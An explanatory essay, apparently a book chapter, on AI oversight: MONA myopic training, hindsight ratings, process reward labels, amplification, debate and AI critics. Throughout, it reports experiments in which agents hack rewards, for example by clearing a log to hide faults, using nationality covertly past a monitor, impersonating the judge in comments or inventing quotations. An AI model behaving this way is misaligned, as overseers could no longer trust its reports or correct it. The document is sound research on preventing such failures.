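Ordinary training credits the decision to clear the log with the later rating, so the agent has an incentive to control everything that links the two. MONA counts only the owner's rating of the clearing itself, which she gave before the report existed, so the report could not have affected it.

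The same diagram shows why waiting is a problem. If the owner bases her rating of the clearing on next month's report, she adds the missing arrow. The agent then has an incentive to control the report, even though training still uses only one rating.

Farquhar and colleagues also tested whether MONA can remove a trick that an agent already knows. In Camera Dropbox, the game where an agent can block a camera to collect a reward twice, they started with an agent that always blocked the camera. MONA with exact approval trained it to behave as intended in about as many training steps as a new agent needed. A MONA agent could still complete a long hack by luck, if every step scored well on its own, but Farquhar and colleagues consider this much less dangerous than training that actively searches for such hacks.

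### Two experiments with language models

Farquhar and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Flash for the task in which a model writes ten tests and then a program. It was already good at such problems, so they told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement. A second language model scored the tests, and this score counted a tenth as much as the program's.

Suppose thorough tests and easy tests both score 0.9, and the program passes 60% of the thorough ones but all of the easy ones. Ignoring some small penalties, the totals are:

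thorough tests = 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.6 = 0.69

easy tests = 0.1 × 0.9 + 1.0 = 1.09

Ordinary reinforcement learning credits the choice of tests with the total reward, so the model learns to write easy ones. Under MONA, that choice earns 0.09 whether or not the tests are easy, so the model has no incentive to switch to easy ones.

The researchers trained ten agents with each method. The ordinary agents ended with higher measured scores but wrote worse programs. Both kinds of agent tried easy tests during training, but only ordinary training reinforced them. In the researchers' examples, the ordinary agent's tests were already narrower after 300 to 400 training steps, before the training curves clearly showed any hacking.

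In the second task, a model rewrote invented loan applications to leave out the applicant's nationality, then decided on them. Each application came with a recorded decision, and the model scored +1 if its decision matched the recorded one and −1 if not. Nationality predicted the recorded decision every time, but whether income exceeded expenses predicted it only 70% of the time. The best average score without using nationality was therefore 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Another language model monitored the rewritten text and penalised any reference to nationality.

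| | Ordinary reinforcement learning | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Average decision score | Above 0.4 | About 0.4 |
| Monitor's penalty, out of 1 | Below 0.002 | Below 0.002 |
| Effect of changing only the nationality | Score falls sharply | Almost none |

These results come from five training runs per method. The last row shows that the ordinary agent's decisions depended on nationality, although its rewritten text hardly ever triggered the monitor.

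The monitor's penalty may not have taught the agent to hide its use of nationality. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty, so the monitor rewarded references to nationality, and the ordinary agent still used it covertly. They suspect that the model tended not to mention nationality even before training. The experiment is good evidence that a monitor can miss information that an agent uses covertly, but weak evidence about what causes the agent to hide it.

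In both tasks, a language model with narrow instructions gave the approval, which left out much of what makes a first step useful. The MONA agents still did well, but each task had only two steps, and the second had its own reward. An agent with forty unrewarded steps before a result would depend much more on the quality of its approval.

### Six ways to construct approval

Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to construct approval, roughly from the safest to the least safe.

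| How the overseer arrives at her approval | Accuracy | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| She predicts how she would finish the job herself | Undervalues actions she couldn't follow up | Highest: an action must help her reach the goal |
| She predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues | Can credit plans she couldn't carry out, but relies on her forecast | Still high: she must see why the action helps |
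| She asks a stronger predictor | Can draw on knowledge she lacks | Depends on whether the predictor serves her aims |
| She finishes the job, in a simulator or in reality, and uses the score | Replaces a forecast with a result, but only for her way of finishing | Prevents hacks she would almost never complete, but not those she might complete unwittingly |
| The agent finishes the job in a simulator | As good as the simulator and its scoring | Removes only hacks that rely on features the simulator lacks |
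| The agent finishes the job in reality | Registers the actual score, including any undeserved part | The same as ordinary reinforcement learning |

The two experiments above used the second method. Methods lower in the table generally let an agent achieve a higher score, because its approval depends less on what the overseer can foresee. But some of that score may come from reward hacks, so predicting the score more accurately doesn't necessarily make approval more accurate.

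In this way, traders in a prediction market could lead an overseer to approve of a hidden hint of nationality in the loan task. The shop owner would run the same risk if she opened a market on the number of freezes in next month's report. She could have the market pay out on customer complaints instead, which the agent would find harder to alter, but she would first have to suspect a problem with the report. A research team could at least tell her why it expected such a good month, if she asked and it had no reason to keep quiet.

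Having the owner finish the job herself has a similar weakness. If the agent clears the log and the owner then takes over, she will write the monthly report from an empty log and give the clearing a high score, unknowingly completing the agent's trick. If the trick had required her to falsify the report deliberately, she would have refused, and the clearing would have earned nothing.

Farquhar and colleagues left a comparison of the six methods in a realistic setting to future work. Heath's short training runs in Camera Dropbox are an early attempt at part of that comparison.

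### When approval came from a real result

Farquhar and colleagues tested one way of basing approval on results. In the loan task, a *frozen* model, which training doesn't change, made the loan decision from each rewritten application. They used the score for that decision as the approval for the rewriting step.

The reward hacking returned in this setup, even though the agent no longer gained from coordinating with its own later behaviour. The decisions changed when the researchers changed only the applicants' nationality, which hadn't happened when a language model judged the rewritten text without seeing the result.

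The training was still myopic, so myopic optimisation alone doesn't provide the protection. The frozen model couldn't learn to cooperate, but it responded consistently to the text, so the agent could learn which text led to high-scoring decisions. A person who finishes the agent's work would also have consistent habits. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that approval should depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, not on its real consequences.

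This is a single experiment in a task whose scoring was designed to favour discrimination. With a perfectly fair score, the same method would have rewarded better rewriting. The danger therefore depends on how much the recorded result differs from what the overseer wants, and she often can't check that difference.

### Step labels computed from final answers

Researchers in mathematics use almost the same calculation to avoid paying people to mark each line. *Math-Shepherd* (2023) is an early example. A language model called the *completer* starts from a given step and finishes the solution several times. Each attempt is a *rollout*, and the step's score is the share that succeed:

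score of a step = rollouts with the right answer / all rollouts

If three of eight rollouts succeed, the step scores 0.375. Training on these labels raised Mistral-7B's accuracy from 77.9% to 84.1% on grade-school problems and from 28.6% to 33.0% on harder ones, without any human labels for the steps.

Checking every step of a 16-step solution with eight rollouts per step takes 128 rollouts. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) reduces this number by starting in the middle. If no rollout from there succeeds, the first mistake is probably in the first half, and the search continues in that half. Four such checks, or 32 rollouts, can narrow 16 steps down to one.

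The labels are easy to produce, but they may not be accurate. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) compared reward models trained on labels from rollouts, from a language model acting as judge, and from people. They tested how well each reward model found the first mistake in a solution, and how often it picked a right answer from eight attempts. The F1 score for finding mistakes runs from 0 to 100 and is high only if the model both locates mistakes and accepts sound solutions.

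| Source of step labels | Training examples | Finding the first mistake (F1) | Right answer chosen from eight attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Language model as judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The two tests rank the methods in opposite orders. The differences in the last column are small, and taking the most common answer did better than all three methods, at 66.2%. The differences in finding mistakes are much larger. The human labels covered a different set of solutions, so the comparison with them isn't exact, but the first two rows used the same solutions.

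The second test does not penalize a reward model for accepting bad reasoning when the final answer is right. Zhang and colleagues therefore looked at 259 solutions to very hard problems that reached the right answer through a faulty step. A reward model trained on *Math-Shepherd*'s labels found the fault in 1.2% of them, and one trained on human labels found it in 28.2%.

Rollouts can mislabel both sound and faulty steps. Zhang and colleagues counted a step as correct if any of eight rollouts succeeded. Suppose the completer succeeds 20% of the time from a sound step, and 10% of the time from a faulty one because it corrects the fault or makes a second mistake that cancels it. The chance of labelling a sound step as wrong is 0.8⁸, or 17%. The chance of labelling a faulty step as correct is 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%. Requiring more rollouts to succeed would catch more faulty steps but reject more sound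 ones, and in the researchers' tests it made the reward models worse.

They got better results by keeping only the solutions where the rollouts and the language-model judge agreed on where the mistake was. This left about 40% of the data, but a reward model trained on it found mistakes about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) still reports that automatic step labels can lag behind human ones and that this kind of filtering helps.

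Zhang and colleagues object that rollouts measure the chance of future success, whereas a step label should record whether the step is correct now. For approval, the chance of future success is closer to the right target, since a correct step may make no progress. A rollout score estimates the step's action value if the completer takes over, which may differ from its value if the agent in training continues. The score also gives full credit when bad reasoning reaches the right answer. Human labels in these experiments were better at identifying faulty steps, but nobody had asked the labellers how much each step improved the chance of a correct solution.

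### The case for hindsight

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* (Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation) that foresight ratings can encourage deception. A customer who rates a shopping chatbot at the end of their conversation has to predict whether she will like what she buys. The chatbot can make her prediction more favorable by telling her that a television has a feature it lacks.

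They propose showing the rater a simulated outcome first. A separate model of the world predicts what would happen after the customer's decision, without using the chatbot's claims as evidence. The chatbot can still influence what she buys, but it can't change what the simulation shows about the product. Liang and colleagues argue that this works even if the simulation is sometimes wrong, because its mistakes don't depend on what the chatbot said.

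The simulation also has to run for long enough. If rewards lie between r_min and r_max, stopping after N further steps can change the estimated difference between two policies by at most

γᴺ⁺¹ × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ at 0.99, the highest possible return is 100, and the limit is 36 points after 100 steps and 0.65 points after 500. If a simulation of the shop's cheaper hosting company ended in November, it would miss the Christmas rush.

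In the main experiment, a customer had one requirement, such as 8K resolution, and a choice of three products. Only the chatbot could see the products' features. Another language model played the customer, compared pairs of conversations and chose the service it preferred. In the hindsight version, this model first learned whether the product it had bought met the requirement.

The researchers scored the customer's true benefit. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying an unsuitable product scores −1. Buying a suitable product scores the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so buying the cheapest one scores 1.

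With one common training algorithm, a small model trained on immediate ratings had a satisfaction rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but an average true benefit of −0.71. Training on hindsight ratings lowered satisfaction to 0.41 and raised the benefit to 0.18. The benefit was still 0.12 when the chatbot's own small model replaced the larger one as the simulator.

Liang and colleagues then had 200 people use one of two trained chatbots in ten shopping scenarios.

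| | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two chatbots almost equally before they learned the outcome. Yet customers of the first would have done better, on average, by buying nothing. This is strong evidence that immediate ratings can fail to reflect a large difference in the quality of advice.

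This is weaker evidence that hindsight would work as well for harder judgements. Participants were shopping for invented requirements, and a single fact showed whether a purchase was suitable. A language model gave the ratings used in training. In a separate check, its preferences matched those of the majority of human participants in all ten scenarios, but a model that agreed with the majority only 80% of the time would also match all ten about one time in nine.

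One of Liang and colleagues' examples shows what a rater can miss by seeing only part of the outcome. A customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks, and suitable ones cost $770 and $950. The chatbot trained on hindsight mentioned only the $950 machine. The customer bought it and would have found that it had adjustable racks, but she would not have learned from the outcome that she had overpaid. The purchase scores 770 / 950 = 0.81 on the researchers' scale. Showing the rater every product's features would expose the omission, but an overseer of a more general agent rarely has a complete list of what the agent could have done instead.

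### Where the two positions are compatible

Farquhar and colleagues reply that *RLHS* addresses single-step reward hacking, such as flattery, which they don't claim MONA prevents. They are concerned with multi-step hacks, and cite the loan experiment as a case where outcome-based feedback brings these back. For future systems much more capable than people, they think it will be safer to use foresight approval and find other ways to deal with single-step hacks.

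The two sets of experiments are consistent. In the television example, the chatbot advises the customer, who decides. The chatbot can't alter the television, and the rater learns the fact she cares about. In the loan task, the rewritten text directly influenced the decision, and the score rewarded something the designers didn't want. Hindsight is therefore most useful when the agent can't tamper with the evidence and the evidence covers what matters. The shop's log fails the first condition, and the dishwasher purchase fails the second. A simulator that faithfully predicted a clean report but left out the frozen website wouldn't help the shop owner either.

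An overseer could also use past outcomes to improve her forecasts without using them to score the actions that produced them. The owner might review fifty old restarts, find that most of the sites froze again within a week, and rate the next restart lower before she knows how it turns out. MONA doesn't reward an action for its effect on her later opinions, so training gives the agent no incentive to falsify the record to influence them. The record could still be wrong for other reasons and mislead her, so she would want to check some of the outcomes against evidence the agent can't reach, such as customers' complaints. Neither group tested this arrangement.

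## Can AI assistance make approval accurate?

The shop owner could ask an AI assistant to check the agent's next proposal before she rates it. The assistant could read a long program in seconds and might notice things she would miss. Her approval would then depend on the assistant's advice, so she would need some reason to trust it.

### Bootstrapping an overseer

Christiano suggested starting with agents that are weak enough for a person to check. Arbital's *Approval-directed bootstrapping* sets out his argument, which goes roughly as follows:

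1. The owner rates the proposals of a weak agent. She can judge them well if she thinks for long enough, and the agent learns from her ratings.
2. A slightly stronger agent proposes an action. She asks the first agent about it before she rates it.
3. The stronger agent learns from these better-informed ratings, and then helps her to rate an agent that is stronger still.
4. She repeats the second and third steps until the available technology, rather than her own ability, limits the agents.

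A single agent can both propose actions and answer her questions about them, so she doesn't need a separate agent for each round. Its answers are actions too, so she can also rate them with its help. She rates only a sample of the actions, and a model learns to predict how she would rate the others. As the agent improves, it gives her better advice for rating its actions.

In every round, the assistant must be able to find out what matters about the stronger agent's action, including anything only that agent knows (the informed oversight problem). It must then tell the owner, who must be able to distinguish good advice from bad. If the first assistant never learned to look for erased logs, it won't warn her about them, and the next agent may learn to erase logs.

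A simple model, which isn't Christiano's, shows when such errors build up. Let e be the share of proposals that the owner misjudges in one round. In the next round she makes some new mistakes, b, and also inherits some from the earlier round through her assistant:

next e = b + k × e

Suppose b is 2% and she starts with no inherited errors. If k is 0.5, because she catches half of what would otherwise carry over, her error rate levels off at 4%. If k is 0.9, it reaches 13% after ten rounds and is still rising. If k is 1.2, it reaches 52% after ten rounds.

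k can be above 1 because training makes overrated actions more common, so a rare mistake in one round can become a habit in the next. The owner can lower k by checking the assistant's advice against other evidence, or by asking a later, stronger assistant to go over her old ratings. But b may also rise, since the proposals get harder to judge in every round.

### Three ways to check a code change

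Suppose the shop's website freezes whenever the payment company is slow to reply. The agent proposes changing the code so that the site sends the payment request again if no reply arrives within five seconds. This would stop the freezes. But the company may already have taken the money when the second request arrives, and the customer would then pay twice. The owner can't read code, so she would probably approve the change.

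**Breaking up the question.** In *amplification*, she divides a question she can't answer into smaller ones and puts them to the assistant:

- What does the site do if a reply takes more than five seconds? It sends a second request.
- Could the company have taken the payment by then? Yes.
- Would it recognise the second request as a repeat? Only if both requests have the same reference number.
- Do they? No, the new code creates a fresh number each time.

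She can now work out for herself that some customers will pay twice. If she still can't trust an answer, she can divide that question too. However, she has to think of the right questions, and the errors add up. If each answer is right 95% of the time and the mistakes are independent, all four are right only 81% of the time.

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) uses Amp(M) to mean a person who answers questions with the help of a model M. M can learn to give the answers that Amp(M) would give, which is called imitative amplification, or to produce whatever Amp(M) approves of most, which is called approval-based amplification.

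An advantage of approval is that people may recognise good ideas they wouldn't have had themselves. But Hubinger points out that approval also gives M a direct incentive to fool the person. If bad ideas take a long time to fail, the method might look better than it is.

**Asking for a critique.** The assistant could instead point out what is wrong with the change: "The second request has a new reference number, so a customer may pay twice." The owner then doesn't have to think of the right question. She can check the criticism by delaying a reply on a test copy of the site and counting the charges. But the assistant may miss the fault, or invent one and lead her to reject a sound repair.

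**Holding a debate.** One model argues for the change and another argues against it, each trying to convince the owner. The opponent says that customers will pay twice. The defender replies that the payment company ignores repeated requests. The opponent answers that it does so only when the reference numbers match, and points to the line that creates a new number. The owner now only has to check whether two numbers are the same, instead of judging the whole payment system.

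The case for debate depends on the hope that a lie is harder to defend than to expose. That is plausible here, because one line of code can settle the dispute. If the debaters disagreed about whether the change would make the site harder to maintain in two years, there might be no single line that could settle it.

### Early results

OpenAI tested written critiques with CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to find faults in ChatGPT's code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) reports that, for code with naturally occurring errors, evaluators preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human-written ones 63% of the time. The critic models also caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did, and found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated "flawless".

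According to OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), people with help from CriticGPT, a model that points out bugs in code, outperformed people without it 60% of the time. This is a modest benefit, since the figure would have been 50% if the help had made no difference. The critic models sometimes invented bugs, but people working with them reported fewer imaginary bugs than the critics did alone, while catching about as many real ones.

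Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which the judge hears from a single adviser. In many experiments, the adviser has to argue for the wrong answer half the time. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) found that debate helped judges answer questions about a passage that only the debaters could read. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024) tested model judges on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics and coding, and found smaller gains. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) suggests that some of the earlier benefit came from debaters quoting evidence the judge couldn't see, rather than from better checking.

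### Does assistance help people judge?

Whether AI assistance makes approval accurate seems to depend on the kind of assistance. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) asked 192 people difficult questions about law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants gave a first answer, discussed the question with a language model and then answered again. They knew the model was usually right but sometimes wrong. Half also read the model's arguments for both possible answers before the discussion.

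In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people, half of them sceptical of mainstream views about COVID-19, judged whether factual claims about the disease were true. They first questioned either one AI adviser or two AI debaters, all of which could cite reference sources.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used topics from science and technology that few people know about, such as supersonic airliners and mirror life. Their experiments included 507 people, about half of whom began with a false belief about the topic. In the debate condition, each person read one debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5.

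| Task and assistance | Right before | Right after | Right if judges always followed the adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law, medicine and Lojban: one model | 55% | 71% | 75% |
| COVID-19: one adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% | about 50% |
| COVID-19: debate | 63.2% | 70.1% | – |
| Little-known technology: one adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% | 50% |
| Little-known technology: debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | – |

In the first row, the conversation made people more accurate, but they would have done better by accepting the model's answer when asked directly. Reading both arguments didn't significantly improve overall accuracy, although an exploratory analysis found that it helped when the model was wrong. In a second study by Recchia and colleagues, people who researched a model's answers online became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

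The other two studies favour debate, but their single adviser was deliberately unreliable. A real assistant that was right 90% of the time would be much harder to beat. In the last row, the group that read a debate also happened to start 10 points lower than the group with one adviser. The 9-point difference in their final scores is probably a fairer measure of debate's advantage than the 16-point gain.

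An accuracy of 57.6% on questions with two possible answers is still poor, but judges were right more often when they were more confident. Among the people who read debates in two of Carro and colleagues' conditions, pooled together, 61.3% answered correctly. Among the 28% who were most confident, 75% did. An owner could therefore act on confident judgements and investigate the rest, though she would still be wrong in a quarter of the confident cases.

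Combining several people's judgements also helped. When Carro and colleagues grouped the judges and weighted their votes by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting people discuss the debate with one another did not improve accuracy further.

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) is closer to the owner's task of checking a proposal for faults. In a default judgment, a court decides a case because the defendant hasn't responded. People checked debt cases against seven requirements, such as the debtor's address and the date of the last payment. For six of the seven, they found at least as large a share of the defects with an AI assistant as without it. They sometimes relied on it too much, but caught most of its mistakes. Each requirement concerned a fact they could look up, which is the situation that amplification is meant to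 create.

### What makes a critique useful to a model judge?

Developers can also replace the human rater with a language model, a method called *reinforcement learning from AI feedback*, or RLAIF. The model may follow written principles, often called a constitution, or a list of criteria for the task, called a rubric. A weaker but trusted model could then judge a stronger one, as bootstrapping requires.

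Elasky and colleagues tested whether a critic helps such a judge. A stronger model proposed a solution to a programming or logic puzzle, and the same model, acting as critic, said whether it agreed. The judge then decided whether the solution was correct. For comparison, the judge was given only the proposer's defence of its solution. They measured accuracy with a score from 0 to 100 that gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge can't do well by approving everything.

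Debate raised this score by 7 to 16 points in three of the five pairs of models, and made no clear difference in the other two. In those three pairs, the share of wrong solutions that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. Accepting wrong solutions is the more important error for training, because an agent learns from whatever the judge accepts.

The successful pairs were those in which the critic was better than the judge at recognising correct solutions and the judge checked the criticism for itself. In one of the unsuccessful pairs, the judge checked the solution in 67–82% of the reviewed cases without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. With a critic, it tended to summarise the criticism instead. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, but the shop owner could make the same mistake if she read a convincing critique without running the test.

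Almost all the benefit came from the first critique. Further rebuttals rarely changed the verdict, so for a single rating the owner could probably use one critique instead of a full debate.

### Training on an assisted judge's verdicts

A judge that is accurate on ordinary solutions may become less accurate once an agent has learned which solutions get its approval. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested this by training a model on a judge's verdicts. A Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model solved mathematics problems, and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged whether its final answers were right. The judge had no answer key and was not updated during training.

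In the debate version, the model that solved the problems also learned to act as a critic. The judge read the solution and the critique, then voted eight times. If six votes favoured the solution, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

| Source of the solver's reward | Best accuracy on new problems | After further training |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Fell |
| Judge with a critique | 74.7% | Stayed near its best |
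| Answer key | 77.3% | Levelled off |

The critique closed 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the answer key, though this was only 2 percentage points. As Kenton and colleagues stress, the last column matters more. Someone who can't check the answers wouldn't know when to stop training, so a method that keeps its accuracy is safer than one that peaks and then declines.

The solver trained on the judge's verdicts alone learned to insert comments impersonating the judge or a critic, and did so in about 90% of its solutions by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The solver trained with a critic didn't develop these tricks, though it still skipped steps.

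This result is useful for approval because each solution is a single action that receives a single rating. A critic might stop an agent from misleading its overseer within one step, which MONA doesn't do.

But the critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early experiments it won almost every time by writing at great length, until the researchers limited it to 50 to 150 words. Such a short limit may also prevent it from explaining a subtle fault. Some critics were told to confirm correct solutions, but their reward depended on rejection, so they learned to quibble. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic made up quotations, which the judge often accepted. Letting the solver reply then improved the judge's verdicts.

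The researchers also tried rewarding a critic for convincing the judge that a correct solution was right or that an incorrect one was wrong. The critic improved only slowly, although the same model could learn to classify solutions accurately when it was the judge. A critic may therefore be able to identify the right answer and still fail to convince the judge.

### Model judges and shared mistakes

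Model judges have sometimes been more accurate than people. In the COVID-19 study, model judges given invented human personalities were right 78.5% of the time after a debate, compared with 70.1% for people and 69.8% for models without personalities. But in *GDPval*, where experts compared pieces of professional work, an automated grader agreed with the experts less often than they agreed with one another.

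Debate didn't reliably help the model judges that Carro and colleagues tested. Without instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this drop narrowly missed statistical significance. A small open model, Gemma-3-4B, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. These models could already answer many of the questions correctly, so an argument had more opportunity to mislead than to inform them.

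Model judges also have known biases. Elasky and colleagues cite earlier work in which strong models agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time but favoured long answers, answers in certain positions and answers they had written themselves. The last bias is a particular problem when a judge resembles the agent it judges. If both learned from the same documents that it is safe to send a payment request twice, the judge will approve the agent's code that does so.

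Adding more copies of the same judge doesn't solve this, because a majority vote can't correct a mistake they all make. Carro and colleagues gave some judges true beliefs and others false ones, and found no significant improvement when they increased panels from three judges to seven.

Using different models as judges helped more than adding judges. When panels of seven judges from different models discussed a debate they had read, their accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3%. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, discussion slightly reduced accuracy, from 50.9% to 48.1%. Even different models may share mistakes learned from similar data, so the owner would still need to test a panel with planted faults.

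### Does the method assume honest assistants?

One objection to bootstrapping is that the owner must already have trustworthy AI to train trustworthy AI. If her assistant is inclined to help the next agent deceive her, its advice will make her approval less accurate.

Debate partly avoids this circle by giving the assistant an incentive to expose faults, whatever other goals it might have. Kenton and colleagues tested a mild version of the problem by telling the solver to give wrong answers. It did so at first, but learned in training to ignore the instruction and eventually solved about as many problems as a normal solver. When they told the critic to mislead a weakened judge, however, training didn't correct it. The critic kept inventing errors and the judge kept accepting them, although the solver's accuracy still improved.

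An instruction in a prompt is also much easier to override than an aim a model has learned. Two capable models might cooperate against the judge. Debate discourages this by rewarding one model exactly as much as it penalizes the other, but that helps only if the models pursue those rewards. Christiano once proposed having a less intelligent system filter whatever an agent told its overseer, but he dropped the idea because the agent might communicate with the filter in ways the overseer couldn't see.

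The person at the start of the chain is a further safeguard, because nobody has to train her to want the right answer. If a model from the previous generation replaces her, its flaws become part of the standard for the next generation.

### Can the better argument lose?

A fluent assistant can also talk the owner out of a correct judgement. In the COVID-19 study, judges who were right kept their answer only 49% of the time when a single adviser argued for the wrong one. An adviser who was right persuaded 75% of the judges who had been wrong. Both good and bad advice therefore had a strong effect, and the judges had limited ability to tell them apart.

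Supporters of debate reply that an equally persuasive opponent can point out the flaws in a bad argument. The same study gives them some support. Judges with mainstream beliefs abandoned a correct answer in 23% of sessions with one adviser, compared with 9% of debates. Debate also made judges' confidence a better guide to their accuracy.

Equal skill doesn't guarantee that the right answer wins, however. In the panels of seven identical model judges, judges who were right but outnumbered gave up their answer 16.5% of the time, while those who were wrong and outnumbered switched to the right answer 8.6% of the time. In mixed panels the pattern reversed. The truth may also be harder to explain than a mistake. The warning about double payments is easy to state, but a sound repair that depends on how three programs interact might lose to a simple, false criticism.

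### Judging actions in progress

Debaters discussing a finished solution have something definite to examine. An agent that works for hours takes thousands of small actions, and many make sense only as part of a plan it hasn't completed. The owner can't stop it for a debate each time it types a command. The sessions in the COVID-19 study took about 11 minutes each. At that rate, debating all 2,880 commands from an eight-hour job would take her 528 hours.

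She could hold debates later on a random 1% of the recorded commands, which would take about five hours, and train a model on her ratings to predict how she would rate the rest. If she wants MONA's protection, the debaters mustn't tell her what each command led to, or she would be giving hindsight approval.

That restriction means the debaters have to argue about the future. The experiments with debate avoided this difficulty because the researchers needed questions whose answers they could check, such as mathematics problems or claims about COVID-19 that published studies could settle. But the owner deciding whether to move to a cheaper hosting company won't know whether she was right until after Christmas.

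An assistant could still tell the owner how many orders the new servers can handle and how many the shop received last December. Those facts might settle the matter if the servers could handle ten times as many orders as last December, or only half as many. But if the servers could only just handle last December's orders, two honest debaters could agree on every fact and still disagree about whether this Christmas will be busier, and the owner would have to make that forecast herself.
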